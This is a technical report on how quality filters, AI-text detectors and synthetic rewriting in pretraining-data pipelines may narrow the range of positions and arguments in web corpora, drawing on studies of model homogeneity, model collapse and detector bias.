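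If a filter treats all human pages alike, the dissenting share falls by the rise in the model-written share multiplied by the gap in dissent between human and model-written pages. In the second row, the model-written share rises by 8.3 percentage points and the gap is 25 points, so dissent falls by 2.1 points. Adding the model-written pages had a larger effect, lowering the share of pages that oppose the bypass from 30% to 23.8% before any filter ran.

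Evidence on whether filters raise the share of model-written text is mixed. Quality classifiers tend to score polished prose higher, but their preference for school subjects may offset this. Audits of discarded writing have found that filters remove some genres and dialects more than others, but have not tested whether filters treat opposing positions differently. There is better evidence on how much models narrow the range of positions when they write.

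### How models argue disputed questions

In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared how people and models answered the same questions. The human essays came from 195 New York Times debates, in which several invited writers responded to each question, and 61 longer forums in the magazine Boston Review. Five models from different companies answered the same questions. Another model extracted each essay's main and supporting arguments and judged which ones substantially overlapped. It agreed with each of two human annotators on 93% of a test set of main arguments.

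An argument counts as unique if it overlaps with no other argument from the same group (people or models) in the same debate. The team adjusted for group size, because an argument is more likely to have a match in a larger group. The stance figures come from the 97 New York Times debates with two clear sides.

| | Human essays | Models' essays |
|---|---|---|
| Unique main arguments, New York Times | 65.3% | 3.4% |
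| Unique main arguments, Boston Review | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Unique supporting arguments among essays with the same main argument | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Supports the proposition | 49.7% | 56.1% |
| Opposes the proposition | 43.1% | 34.5% |
| Takes a strong stance on either side | 76.1% | 63.4% |

In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models generated an argument for keeping basic hygiene and giving up the pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine human writers made the same argument. Others wrote about religious purification, cultural differences in what counts as clean, or the need for more hand washing.

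The models differed from people much more in their arguments than in the sides they took. They opposed the proposition 8.6 percentage points less often than people did, compared with a gap of 25 points in the bypass example. At a gap of 8.6 points, a filter that raised the model-written share from 25% to 33% would lower opposition in the corpus by only 0.7 points. A corpus could therefore keep nearly the same balance of views for and against while losing many of the reasons people give for them.

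The comparison probably overstates the difference on the web. Editors who invite several writers to a debate usually want them to disagree, so these essays may be more varied than ordinary pages. The models also received only the question, whereas someone using a chatbot to write a web page about a bypass may tell it which side to take.

Kim and colleagues tested two kinds of more detailed prompt. When they asked each model for a varied set of essays, between 45% and 82% of its main arguments were unique, and the share supporting the proposition fell to 49.6%, almost the same as for people. But a typical model still covered only about half of the distinct human arguments. Together, the five models produced 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that only one had made.

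In the other test, giving the model a human writer's main argument and tone, along with a short anonymized biography, only partly restored the variety of supporting arguments. A resident who asks a chatbot to argue against the bypass can thus add an opposing page to the web, but the page will probably give more general reasons than she would have given herself.

Heavy AI editing may also remove a writer's position. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports an experiment in which people wrote about whether money buys happiness. The share of essays that took neither side was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among people who used AI extensively than in the control group.

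Filters could favor common arguments directly, too. Kim and colleagues report that automatic evaluators of human preference favored both common arguments and model-written essays. If the annotator models behind quality classifiers have the same bias, pages with unusual arguments could score lower.

### Similar answers from different models

Web text from many models would be more varied if the models wrote differently from one another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this by collecting 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They measured the cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river.

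These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar varied answers would be. Random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two answers to the same request share a subject and usually a format. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore looked at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some sameness remains after allowing for the shared request. Neither team collected human answers to the same requests, which would show how much of that sameness is specific to models.

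Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the time test with 15 newer models. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river, but there were 36 other comparisons, most of them rare. Answers about time were among the least varied across the twelve subjects they tried. Changing the prompt reliably increased variety. Model-written pages on the web come from many different prompts, so they may vary more than answers in experiments that repeat one prompt.

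Book reviews are closer than metaphors to positions on a disputed question, since reviewers disagree about a book's merits. According to *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), human reviews covered 97.6% of the perspectives identified for each book, while reviews from five models covered 28.5% to 43.4%. Asking GPT-4.1 to write as different personas raised its coverage from 35.9% to 50.4%.

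Models also narrow the range of factual answers. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) found that leading models often return to a few standard answers when many are valid. That range may be widening, however. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) found that the variety of claims models made about 155 topics had generally increased over time, although every system it tested still gave less varied claims than a basic web search.

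Tripto and colleagues found that model-written comments on a YouTube video could be as varied as human ones in small sets, but their variety fell faster as the sets grew. Changing a single model's sampling settings made no significant difference. Combining models increased variety more, especially when the models came from different companies, although the benefit shrank with each one added. A crawl can contain thousands of pages on one question, so experiments with a few answers per model may underestimate how repetitive those pages are.

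### Similarity of meaning on the web

Dolezal and colleagues looked for a loss of variety in web pages. They took 33 monthly samples of newly published pages from August 2022 to May 2025 and calculated the average similarity between the pages' embeddings in each month. Pages tended to be more similar to one another in months with more model-written text (correlation 0.47, p = 0.004). The average similarity was 0.0701 among pages that a detector classed as model-written, 33% higher than the 0.0526 among the others.

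Both averages are close to zero because random web pages rarely share a subject. Model-written pages may be more similar only because more of them describe products and services. Embeddings also capture subject matter far better than stance, so an article supporting the bypass could have nearly the same embedding as one opposing it. A crawl could therefore lose most of the articles on one side with little change in average similarity.

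Another weakness of the correlation is that the model-written share rose through most of the period, so anything else that made web pages more alike over those years would also produce a correlation. The study therefore supports a link between model-written text and less varied content, but it is weak evidence about the range of positions. It found no significant link between model-written text and similarity of writing style (correlation 0.24, p = 0.17), although 83% of the US adults surveyed believed that distinct writing styles were disappearing.

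Tone is a better clue to dissent. Model-written pages had an average positive-sentiment score of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for other pages. Complaints and objections usually sound negative, so model-written pages probably contain fewer of them. But much of the difference could come from commercial pages, such as cheerful descriptions of garden furniture, which don't express a position on any dispute.

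### Political content in finished corpora

If filters strongly changed the balance of political views, corpora with different filters should differ politically. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compared four corpora: RefinedWeb, the Pile, Dolma 3 and the more heavily filtered Dolmino 3. Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3 supplied successive stages of training for Olmo 3.

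The team sampled about 175,000 to 474,000 English documents from each corpus. Two language models together classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and neutral included documents with no political content.

| Corpus | Left- or right-leaning documents | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | 6.0% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | 4.9% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | 4.5% | 2.27 |
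| The Pile | 6.2% | 2.55 |

Another model judged whether documents supported or opposed each of eight policies, such as restricting migration or expanding the welfare state. If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, the corpus has a stance score of

(S − O) / (S + O)

Each corpus has a score for each of eight policies, which is 1 if every document with a stance supports the policy and −1 if every one opposes it. Ceron and colleagues correlated the scores for every pair of corpora. The six correlations ranged from 0.93 to nearly 1 and averaged 0.96. They concluded that curation largely preserves a corpus's broad political orientation.

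The study compared finished corpora and did not compare the pages a filter kept with those it discarded. If all four pipelines had removed the same kinds of political forum post, the corpora could closely resemble one another while differing from the web. The Pile dates from 2020 and RefinedWeb from 2023, so these two also provide little evidence of what happens when a filter is applied to text containing large amounts of chatbot prose.

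A high correlation also doesn't mean that minority views are as common after filtering as before. Suppose a corpus has scores of −0.4, 0 and 0.4 on three policies, and filtering changes them to −0.8, 0 and 0.8. The correlation between the two sets is 1 because the scores remain in proportion. But on the first and third policies, the minority side has fallen from 30% of the documents with a stance to 10%.

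RefinedWeb and the Pile differed significantly from both Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3 in their levels of support for open foreign policy and free-market economics. The direction of support was the same in all four corpora, so the correlation stayed high.

The closest comparison to before and after filtering is between Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3, although Dolmino 3 is a separate mixture, not a filtered subset of Dolma 3. Their stance scores have a correlation of 0.994. In a count of politically slanted documents from 94 US news outlets, those from left-leaning outlets made up 1.09% of Dolma 3 and 0.10% of Dolmino 3, while those from right-leaning outlets made up 0.20% and 0.02%. Partisan news was about a tenth as common in Dolmino 3, the more filtered corpus, but the balance between the two sides changed little.

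Rare positions are even harder to track. The stance score groups people who want slightly fewer visas with people who want to end all immigration. Even with finer labels, measuring rare views requires large samples. If 1,000 sampled pages take a side on migration and 1% of those express an unusual position, the sample contains only ten such pages. If a filter halved the position's share, a second sample of the same size would contain about five, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

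A direct test would apply the stance labels to kept and discarded pages from the same crawl, then use the method from *Argument Collapse* to count the distinct arguments in each. The two samples would need to be the same size, since a larger sample contains more arguments even if its authors are no more varied.

### Filter fingerprints in model output

Ceron and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.88 between the political stance scores of corpora and those of the models trained on them. This doesn't prove that the corpora caused the models' stances, but other evidence shows that models reproduce even small traces of how developers filtered their data.

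Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained a small neural network to identify which corpus a text came from. It identified the source of 74.8% of texts from C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, compared with 33.3% for guessing, although all three corpora start from Common Crawl and use similar filters. When the task was to separate C4 from FineWeb, the network got about 88% right and two machine-learning researchers got 63%.

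The network was even more accurate on RefinedWeb, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, at 89.8%. Mansour and Heckel then had three models, each trained on a different one of these corpora, generate 8,192 texts each from a single opening token. The same network, which had not been trained on generated text, matched 89.2% of them to the right corpus, so training had preserved almost all of the differences between the corpora.

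Much of this fingerprint comes from formatting and vocabulary. For example, the program that extracted DCLM's text often put blank lines between sentences. Removing the formatting lowered the network's accuracy at telling C4 from FineWeb from 87.4% to 72.4%. Word counts alone gave 63.5%, and guessing would give 50%. Mansour and Heckel stress that "fingerprint" does not mean a social bias. Their result makes it plausible that a filter's effect on positions would also reach the model, but they did not test stance.

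One study trained seven small models, each on a different corpus, and an eighth on an equal mixture of the corpora, to test how well models trained on one corpus predict other text. The FineWeb-Edu model had the lowest perplexity on FineWeb-Edu text, at 23.7, but the highest on Paloma, at 66.3. Paloma is a benchmark that includes Twitter and Reddit posts, academic writing and code. The DCLM model scored 42.2 on it and the mixture model 41.2. FineWeb-Edu's filter thus left its model worse at predicting varied kinds of writing, while DCLM's filter, which is about as strict, did not.

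### Repeated rounds of training

If models reproduce the limits of their training data and people publish the output, the next crawl may contain a narrower range of text than the last. Model collapse is the loss of quality or variety when models train on text from earlier models. Rare kinds of text tend to disappear first, because a model trained on only a few examples of them may never generate another.

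In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on human posts and had it write new ones. They added these to a pool with fresh human posts, trained a new model on a sample from the pool, and repeated the process for 20 generations. With tweets, quality and variety barely fell when one in sixteen of the posts added each round was model-written. The losses grew as that share rose to about half, and levelled off above that.

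The team repeated the experiment with 800 groups of posts and articles to find out which lost the most quality and variety. Both losses were larger in groups with a more varied vocabulary and smaller in groups that a language model rated higher for quality. Groups with a greater variety of meaning generally lost less quality.

These results partly count against the idea that filtering speeds up the narrowing. Quality filters raise the rated quality of a corpus and probably make its vocabulary less varied by removing slang and fragments. In the experiment, both higher rated quality and a less varied vocabulary went with smaller losses of variety. But the experiment measured those losses relative to the first generation's output, and sets that started out more varied tended to stay more varied. A filtered corpus might therefore lose little in later rounds and still hold less variety than an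 unfiltered one.

The team also trained models on a mixture of Wikipedia, Reddit and Twitter text. The properties of one site's text rarely affected generated text in the style of another. Keeping many varied encyclopedia articles may therefore do little to keep generated forum posts varied.

In a separate experiment with tweets by US senators, Kovač and colleagues varied the proportion from the left and right. Over the generations, neutral tweets became more common, those at both extremes became less common, and the share of moderately partisan tweets stayed about the same. On average, strongly partisan mixtures became less partisan, a moderately left-leaning one moved further left, and a moderately right-leaning one ended up leaning left.

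None of these loops included a quality filter. A filter that favored neutral prose could speed up the loss of extreme positions. The models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, and the team fine-tuned them instead of training from scratch, so the size of the effect in pretraining could be quite different.

### Selection in every round

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyzed what happens when someone selects from a model's output before the next model trains on it. They had in mind people who generate several images and publish the one they like best. Each output x has a reward r(x), and outputs with a higher reward are more likely to be chosen. If people choose from a very large number of outputs, the probability of x in the next generation is

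pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · exp(r(x)) / average of exp(r)

Outputs with above-average exp(r), where r is the reward, become more common, and those below average become rarer. Ferbach and colleagues proved that a model ends up producing only the highest-reward outputs if every generation trains only on selected output. Choosing from fewer outputs slows this down. With four to choose from, for example, no output can become more than four times as common in one round.

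The same equation describes a filter if the filter's pass rate replaces exp(r). The filter described earlier keeps 10% of pages supporting the bypass and 8% of those opposing it. If each new model reproduces the balance of its training text exactly, each round multiplies the odds of an opposing page by 0.8. If every round also trains only on filtered model output, an opposing share that starts at 30% falls to 12% after five rounds and 4% after ten.

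Fresh human text stops the decline. Ferbach and colleagues proved that when every generation also trains on a fixed proportion of real data, the distance from the original distribution stays bounded. For the bypass example, the table shows where the opposing share settles if 30% of new human pages continue to oppose the bypass.

| Human text in each round's training data | If human text skips the filter | If human text goes through the filter too |
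|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 26% | 22% |

The last column is more realistic because web text written by people goes through the same filters as model-written text. It still assumes that the filter treats supporters and opponents differently, which no one has shown for the usual quality filters. It also assumes that models don't favor the majority position themselves. If they did, as the debate essays suggest, the opposing share would settle lower.

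*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) considers selection that changes as people's preferences shift towards what models show them. If training relies only on selected model output, an option with an early advantage eventually displaces all the others, and the starting point can affect which option wins. Adding enough text from a fixed outside source leads to the same stable outcome from any starting point.

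Something similar could happen with quality classifiers if each new annotator model has trained on text its predecessor rated highly. To detect such a shift, developers could use ratings from people, or from an older model that stays the same, as a fixed standard.

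## Filtering choices that change the share of model-written text

Besides selecting for variety, developers who want less model-written text in a corpus can run an AI-text detector over it, use only pages from before late 2022, or loosen the filters that favor polished prose. Others add model-written text on purpose.

### Filtering with a detector

Researchers tried detectors of model-written text as a quality filter before ChatGPT existed. In *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality*, Bahri, Metzler and colleagues (2020) scored 500 million English pages from Common Crawl with OpenAI's detector for GPT-2 output to find out whether pages that looked machine-generated were also badly written.

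Two raters graded 105 long pages as incomprehensible, poorly written or well written. A third of the pages came from the 0.5% that the detector scored as most machine-like, a third from the middle and a third from the least machine-like 0.5%. The detector's ranking correlated with the raters' grades at 0.74, compared with 0.45 for a classifier trained on spam email. The correlation would probably be weaker on ordinary pages, because two thirds of this sample came from the extremes.

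In 2020, pages that resembled machine-written text were low quality because GPT-2 often wrote incoherently. The pages that the detector flagged included machine translations and text stuffed with search keywords, which made as little sense. Current chatbots write clear, grammatical prose, so a detector that recognizes it will flag pages that raters would call well written. A detector and a quality classifier would once have removed many of the same pages, but now the detector might remove a generated article on boiler pressure that the classifier would keep.

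Even a detector with a small error rate removes many human-written pages from a crawl. The average snapshot in Visokay and colleagues' sample has about 570 million English-only pages with enough text. If 33% of them are model-written, people wrote about 380 million. The table shows the effect of filtering these pages with two detectors.

| | Open Pangram | Pangram's commercial detector |
|---|---|---|
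| Human pages wrongly flagged | 4.5% | 0.01% |
| Model-written pages caught | 72% | 87% |
| Human pages lost | 17 million | 40,000 |
| Model-written pages left | 53 million | 24 million |
| Model-written share afterwards | 13% | 6% |

The rates for model-written pages were measured mostly on text from around 2023, so both detectors may miss a larger share of text from newer models. The commercial detector's 0.01% error rate is based on two false positives, too few to estimate the rate precisely, but it is clearly very low.

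The commercial detector's main drawback is its price. At about 7 cents a page, based on He and Govindan's estimate, checking 570 million pages would cost nearly $40 million. Running the detector after a quality classifier that keeps 8% of pages would reduce the cost to about $3 million.

Open Pangram's error rate is about six times as high on pages that mix English with another language. These pages make up a quarter of a snapshot, so the filter could discard tens of millions of human-written ones.

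Detectors also flag human writing that a model has only touched up. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), Llama 2 made extremely minor edits to human texts, and ZeroGPT flagged 32% of the results, Pangram 43% and GPTZero 65%. A filter based on these detectors would remove many pages in which a person supplied the facts, opinions and most of the words.

Whether that counts as an error depends on what the developer wants to remove. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues, 2026) collected texts that people and models had written together, with a record of every edit. It found that detectors often work well for one definition of AI-generated text but not for all. A detector chosen to catch edited pages would remove the nurse's post about her ward along with the content farms.

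### Whose comments detectors flag

A detector can also change the balance of opinion if it makes more mistakes on one side's writing. In *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems*, Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues (2026) ran several detectors on Reddit and YouTube comments from 2019, when hardly anyone was posting model-written comments, so nearly every flag is a mistake.

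The table shows results for two political forums on Reddit. The last column gives the Democratic forum's share of the comments left after a filter removes the flagged ones, assuming both forums start with the same number.

| Detector | Democratic forum flagged | Republican forum flagged | Democratic share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 62.5% | 40.0% | 38% |
| RAIDAR | 17.9% | 11.2% | 48% |
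| Binoculars | 15.2% | 14.6% | 50% |
| Ghostbuster | 13.3% | 18.1% | 51% |

RADAR would cause a large shift, but it flags so many human comments that it would be a poor filter for any corpus. The other three detectors change the balance by at most two percentage points, and Ghostbuster shifts it toward the Democratic forum. Dutta and colleagues conclude that detectors flag liberal discourse slightly more often than conservative discourse.

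The YouTube results are mixed too. RADAR, RAIDAR and Ghostbuster all flagged comments on MSNBC videos more often than comments on Fox News videos. But RAIDAR and Ghostbuster flagged comments on videos from CNN, also classed as liberal in the audit, less often than those on Fox News videos. Nobody labeled the individual comments by political position, so differences in subject or style could explain the gaps. The audit is good evidence that a detector can flag one community's text more often than another's, but which community is flagged more depends on the detector.

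Some gaps between other groups are larger. Ghostbuster flagged 27% to 30% of YouTube comments about LGBTQ+ people, compared with 17% to 21% of comments on the same channels in general. Binoculars flagged 21% of comments on a Reddit forum about Black Twitter, a larger share than on either political forum, but RAIDAR and Ghostbuster flagged a smaller share there. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-2 detector flagged posts from autism-centered forums more often than other Reddit posts. Short texts such as comments are hard for detectors to classify, so the gaps may be smaller on full web pages.

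Retraining can reduce the errors without making them more even. Dutta and colleagues repeatedly retrained RAIDAR on human comments that it had wrongly flagged. Its error rate fell from 14.8% to 9.3% on Fox News comments, but only from 16.9% to 15.3% on MSNBC comments, so the gap between the two channels grew from about 2 points to 6. Developers who use a detector would therefore need to check its error rate for each side of a dispute, not just overall, and could do so with pages from before 2022.

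### Using only text from before late 2022

Limiting a corpus to older crawls, as DCLM did, excludes nearly all model-written text without a detector. Those crawls still contain machine translations and some early generated text. Bahri and colleagues saw a jump in low-quality pages at the start of 2019 and suggested that better text generators might have caused it.

A date limit has to apply to the date of the snapshot, because publication dates are rare and unreliable. The limit also excludes every page that people have written since that date. Dolezal and colleagues found that 35% of new pages were model-written, and at that share the limit excludes nearly two new human-written pages for each model-written one.

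The corpus also stops recording how disputes develop. If a town debated a bypass in 2021 and opened it in 2024, the corpus would contain the original objections but nothing from residents who changed their minds after it opened. It would contain no positions on questions that first came up after 2022.

Some recent corpora include newer text. The web data for *Olmo 3* comes from 104 snapshots from mid-2013 to late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release.

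Developers could compromise by using all the older snapshots and taking newer pages only from sites with little model-written text, such as .edu and .gov sites. But the newer text would then come mostly from universities and public bodies, and would leave out sources such as local forums.

### Filtering less

Loosening the filters brings back discarded human writing but also lets in more model-written pages. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (May 2026), Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto tested whether large models need filtered text at all. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from a pool of 240 trillion tokens of pre-2023 Common Crawl text. Keeping only English text left 28% of the sample. A reconstruction of RefinedWeb's rules left 13%, and the full DCLM-Baseline pipeline left 2.1%.

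They then trained models of different sizes on each version, often repeating the text many times, and measured how well the models predicted three other collections. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse when trained on the unfiltered text than on any other version, except perhaps DCLM's. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text eventually gave the best results.

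The computing power needed for unfiltered text to beat filtered text rises steeply with the size of the pool. A billion-parameter model needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample before unfiltered text beat text filtered with RefinedWeb's rules, and about ten passes through a 10-billion-token sample. The team projects that unfiltered text would win for the whole pool at around 10^30 arithmetic operations. They estimate that the largest current training runs use about 5 × 10^26, one two-thousandth of that, and cite a forecast of 10^29 by 2030. The projection could be far off because it extends results from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times as large.

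Dropping a filter lowers the model-written share only if the filter's pass ratio, the rate at which it keeps model-written pages divided by the rate at which it keeps human ones, was above 1. Suppose a crawl has 670 human and 330 model-written pages, and a classifier with a pass ratio of 1.75 keeps 80 pages, 43 of them human. Dropping the classifier lowers the model-written share from 46% to 33% and keeps all 670 human pages, including the forum posts. If the pass ratio were 0.9, dropping the classifier would raise the share from 31% to 33%.

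Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto point out that their pool probably contains little AI-generated text, and that it is unclear whether a larger amount would do harm. In their experiments, adding documents with shuffled words improved the results of a 330-million-parameter model, even at twice the amount of the original text. They do expect harm from text that looks reliable but gets facts wrong, such as a page that names Copenhagen as the capital of France. Generated pages can contain such confident errors. In the old crawl, pages that supported the right answer to a test question outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one. Nobody has repeated the count on a 2026 crawl.

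The experiments also say little about whether to stop removing duplicates, because small random samples contain far fewer copies than the whole crawl does.

Developers could keep filtering but correct the rules that discard too much. *ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to mark which of 5,000 pages were worth keeping, then compared the results with common filtering rules. Depending on the rule, the model marked 31% to 65% of the dropped pages as worth keeping.

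### Adding model-written text on purpose

Some developers rewrite pages to get more usable text. Su and colleagues built Nemotron-CC from 4.4 trillion tokens of web text and 1.9 trillion tokens that a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model wrote from it. The model rewrote 403 billion tokens of low-quality pages into 336 billion tokens in the style of Wikipedia, to remove noise and errors. It also turned 451 billion tokens of high-quality pages into 1.5 trillion tokens of questions and answers, summaries, lists and other formats. Training on the same pages repeatedly helps less and less after about four rounds, and the extra versions reduce the need to do so.

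Synthetic text added to Nemotron-CC makes up 30% of its tokens. If 10% of the tokens from the web were also model-written, the total would be 37%. A smaller, high-quality version of the corpus is about 45% synthetic. Adding synthetic text can raise the model-written share as much as a strongly biased filter can.

Replacing web pages with model-written versions can improve a model's benchmark scores, which explains why developers do it. When Su and colleagues replaced low-quality pages with rewrites, a model's average score on ten tasks rose from 52.5 to 54.0. Replacing half of the repeats of high-quality pages with synthetic versions raised the average from 55.8 to 56.7. But rewriting the low-quality pages lowered the MMLU score from 48.2 to 47.1. The team suggests that such drops may mean the rewriting introduced false information.

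For ReScraper, Yu and colleagues trained a 600-million-parameter model to extract the main text of each page and then keep it, cut parts of it, rewrite it or delete the page. The training examples for rewriting were pages that a larger model had rejected but that FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored at least 1 out of 5.

Researchers applied ReScraper to 18 million pages and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the result. Without ReScraper's rewrites, the model's average score on 22 tasks fell from 27.3 to 25.2, a relative drop of 7.8%. The rewrites, which are model-written versions of pages people wrote, increased the corpus from 6.6 to 7.4 billion tokens, so they make up about a tenth of it.

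### Whether a rewrite keeps the writer's position

Rewriting could save the content of human-written pages that a filter would otherwise discard, but neither team tested whether it preserves the writer's position. Yu and colleagues compared each rewrite with its original using BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their embeddings and gives 1 for identical texts. The average score was 0.89. A rewrite that changed "residents oppose the bypass" to "residents discuss the bypass" could still score high because only one word differs. Su and colleagues did not check their rewrites for accuracy, faithfulness to the originals or loss of variety.

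The rewriting instructions give some reason to expect losses. Su and colleagues told the model to preserve facts and concrete details such as numbers, but one of their prompts also told it to disregard uninformative content, which could include a resident's opinion. In Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's experiment, a Wikipedia-style rewrite changed the "I" in a tea review to "a user".

A rewrite might turn the resident's forum post against the bypass, which ends with "cheers council", into "Some residents have criticized the bypass because of heavy traffic near a school." That sentence records the objection but no longer argues against the bypass. A small model could also miss the sarcasm and report that the writer thanked the council. However, ReScraper would probably delete the post rather than rewrite it, because a complaint with no educational content is unlikely to score 1.

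Cutting parts of a page is less likely to distort the writer's position than rewriting it, because the remaining sentences keep their original words. But cutting can still remove signs that a person wrote the text. In one example from Yu and colleagues, ReScraper kept a blogger's post about house prices but deleted the closing invitation to email comments and questions.

To measure how rewriting affects the positions expressed in opinion pages, someone could label several hundred pages before and after rewriting and count how many positions became neutral or reversed. The sample should include short, informal posts, since polished articles probably change least.

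### How developers treat generated web pages

Developers disagree about model-written pages in web crawls. DCLM's developers kept them out with a date limit, while Hugging Face saw no drastic harm in those it found. *Olmo 3* describes an English filter and rules against sentences with many capitalized words or suspicious patterns, but these steps do not check whether a model wrote a page.

Text that developers generate themselves is easier to track than model-written text collected from the web. Su and colleagues published the synthetic part of Nemotron-CC separately from the web text, so other teams can leave it out. Chatbot-written pages within the web text are not labeled.
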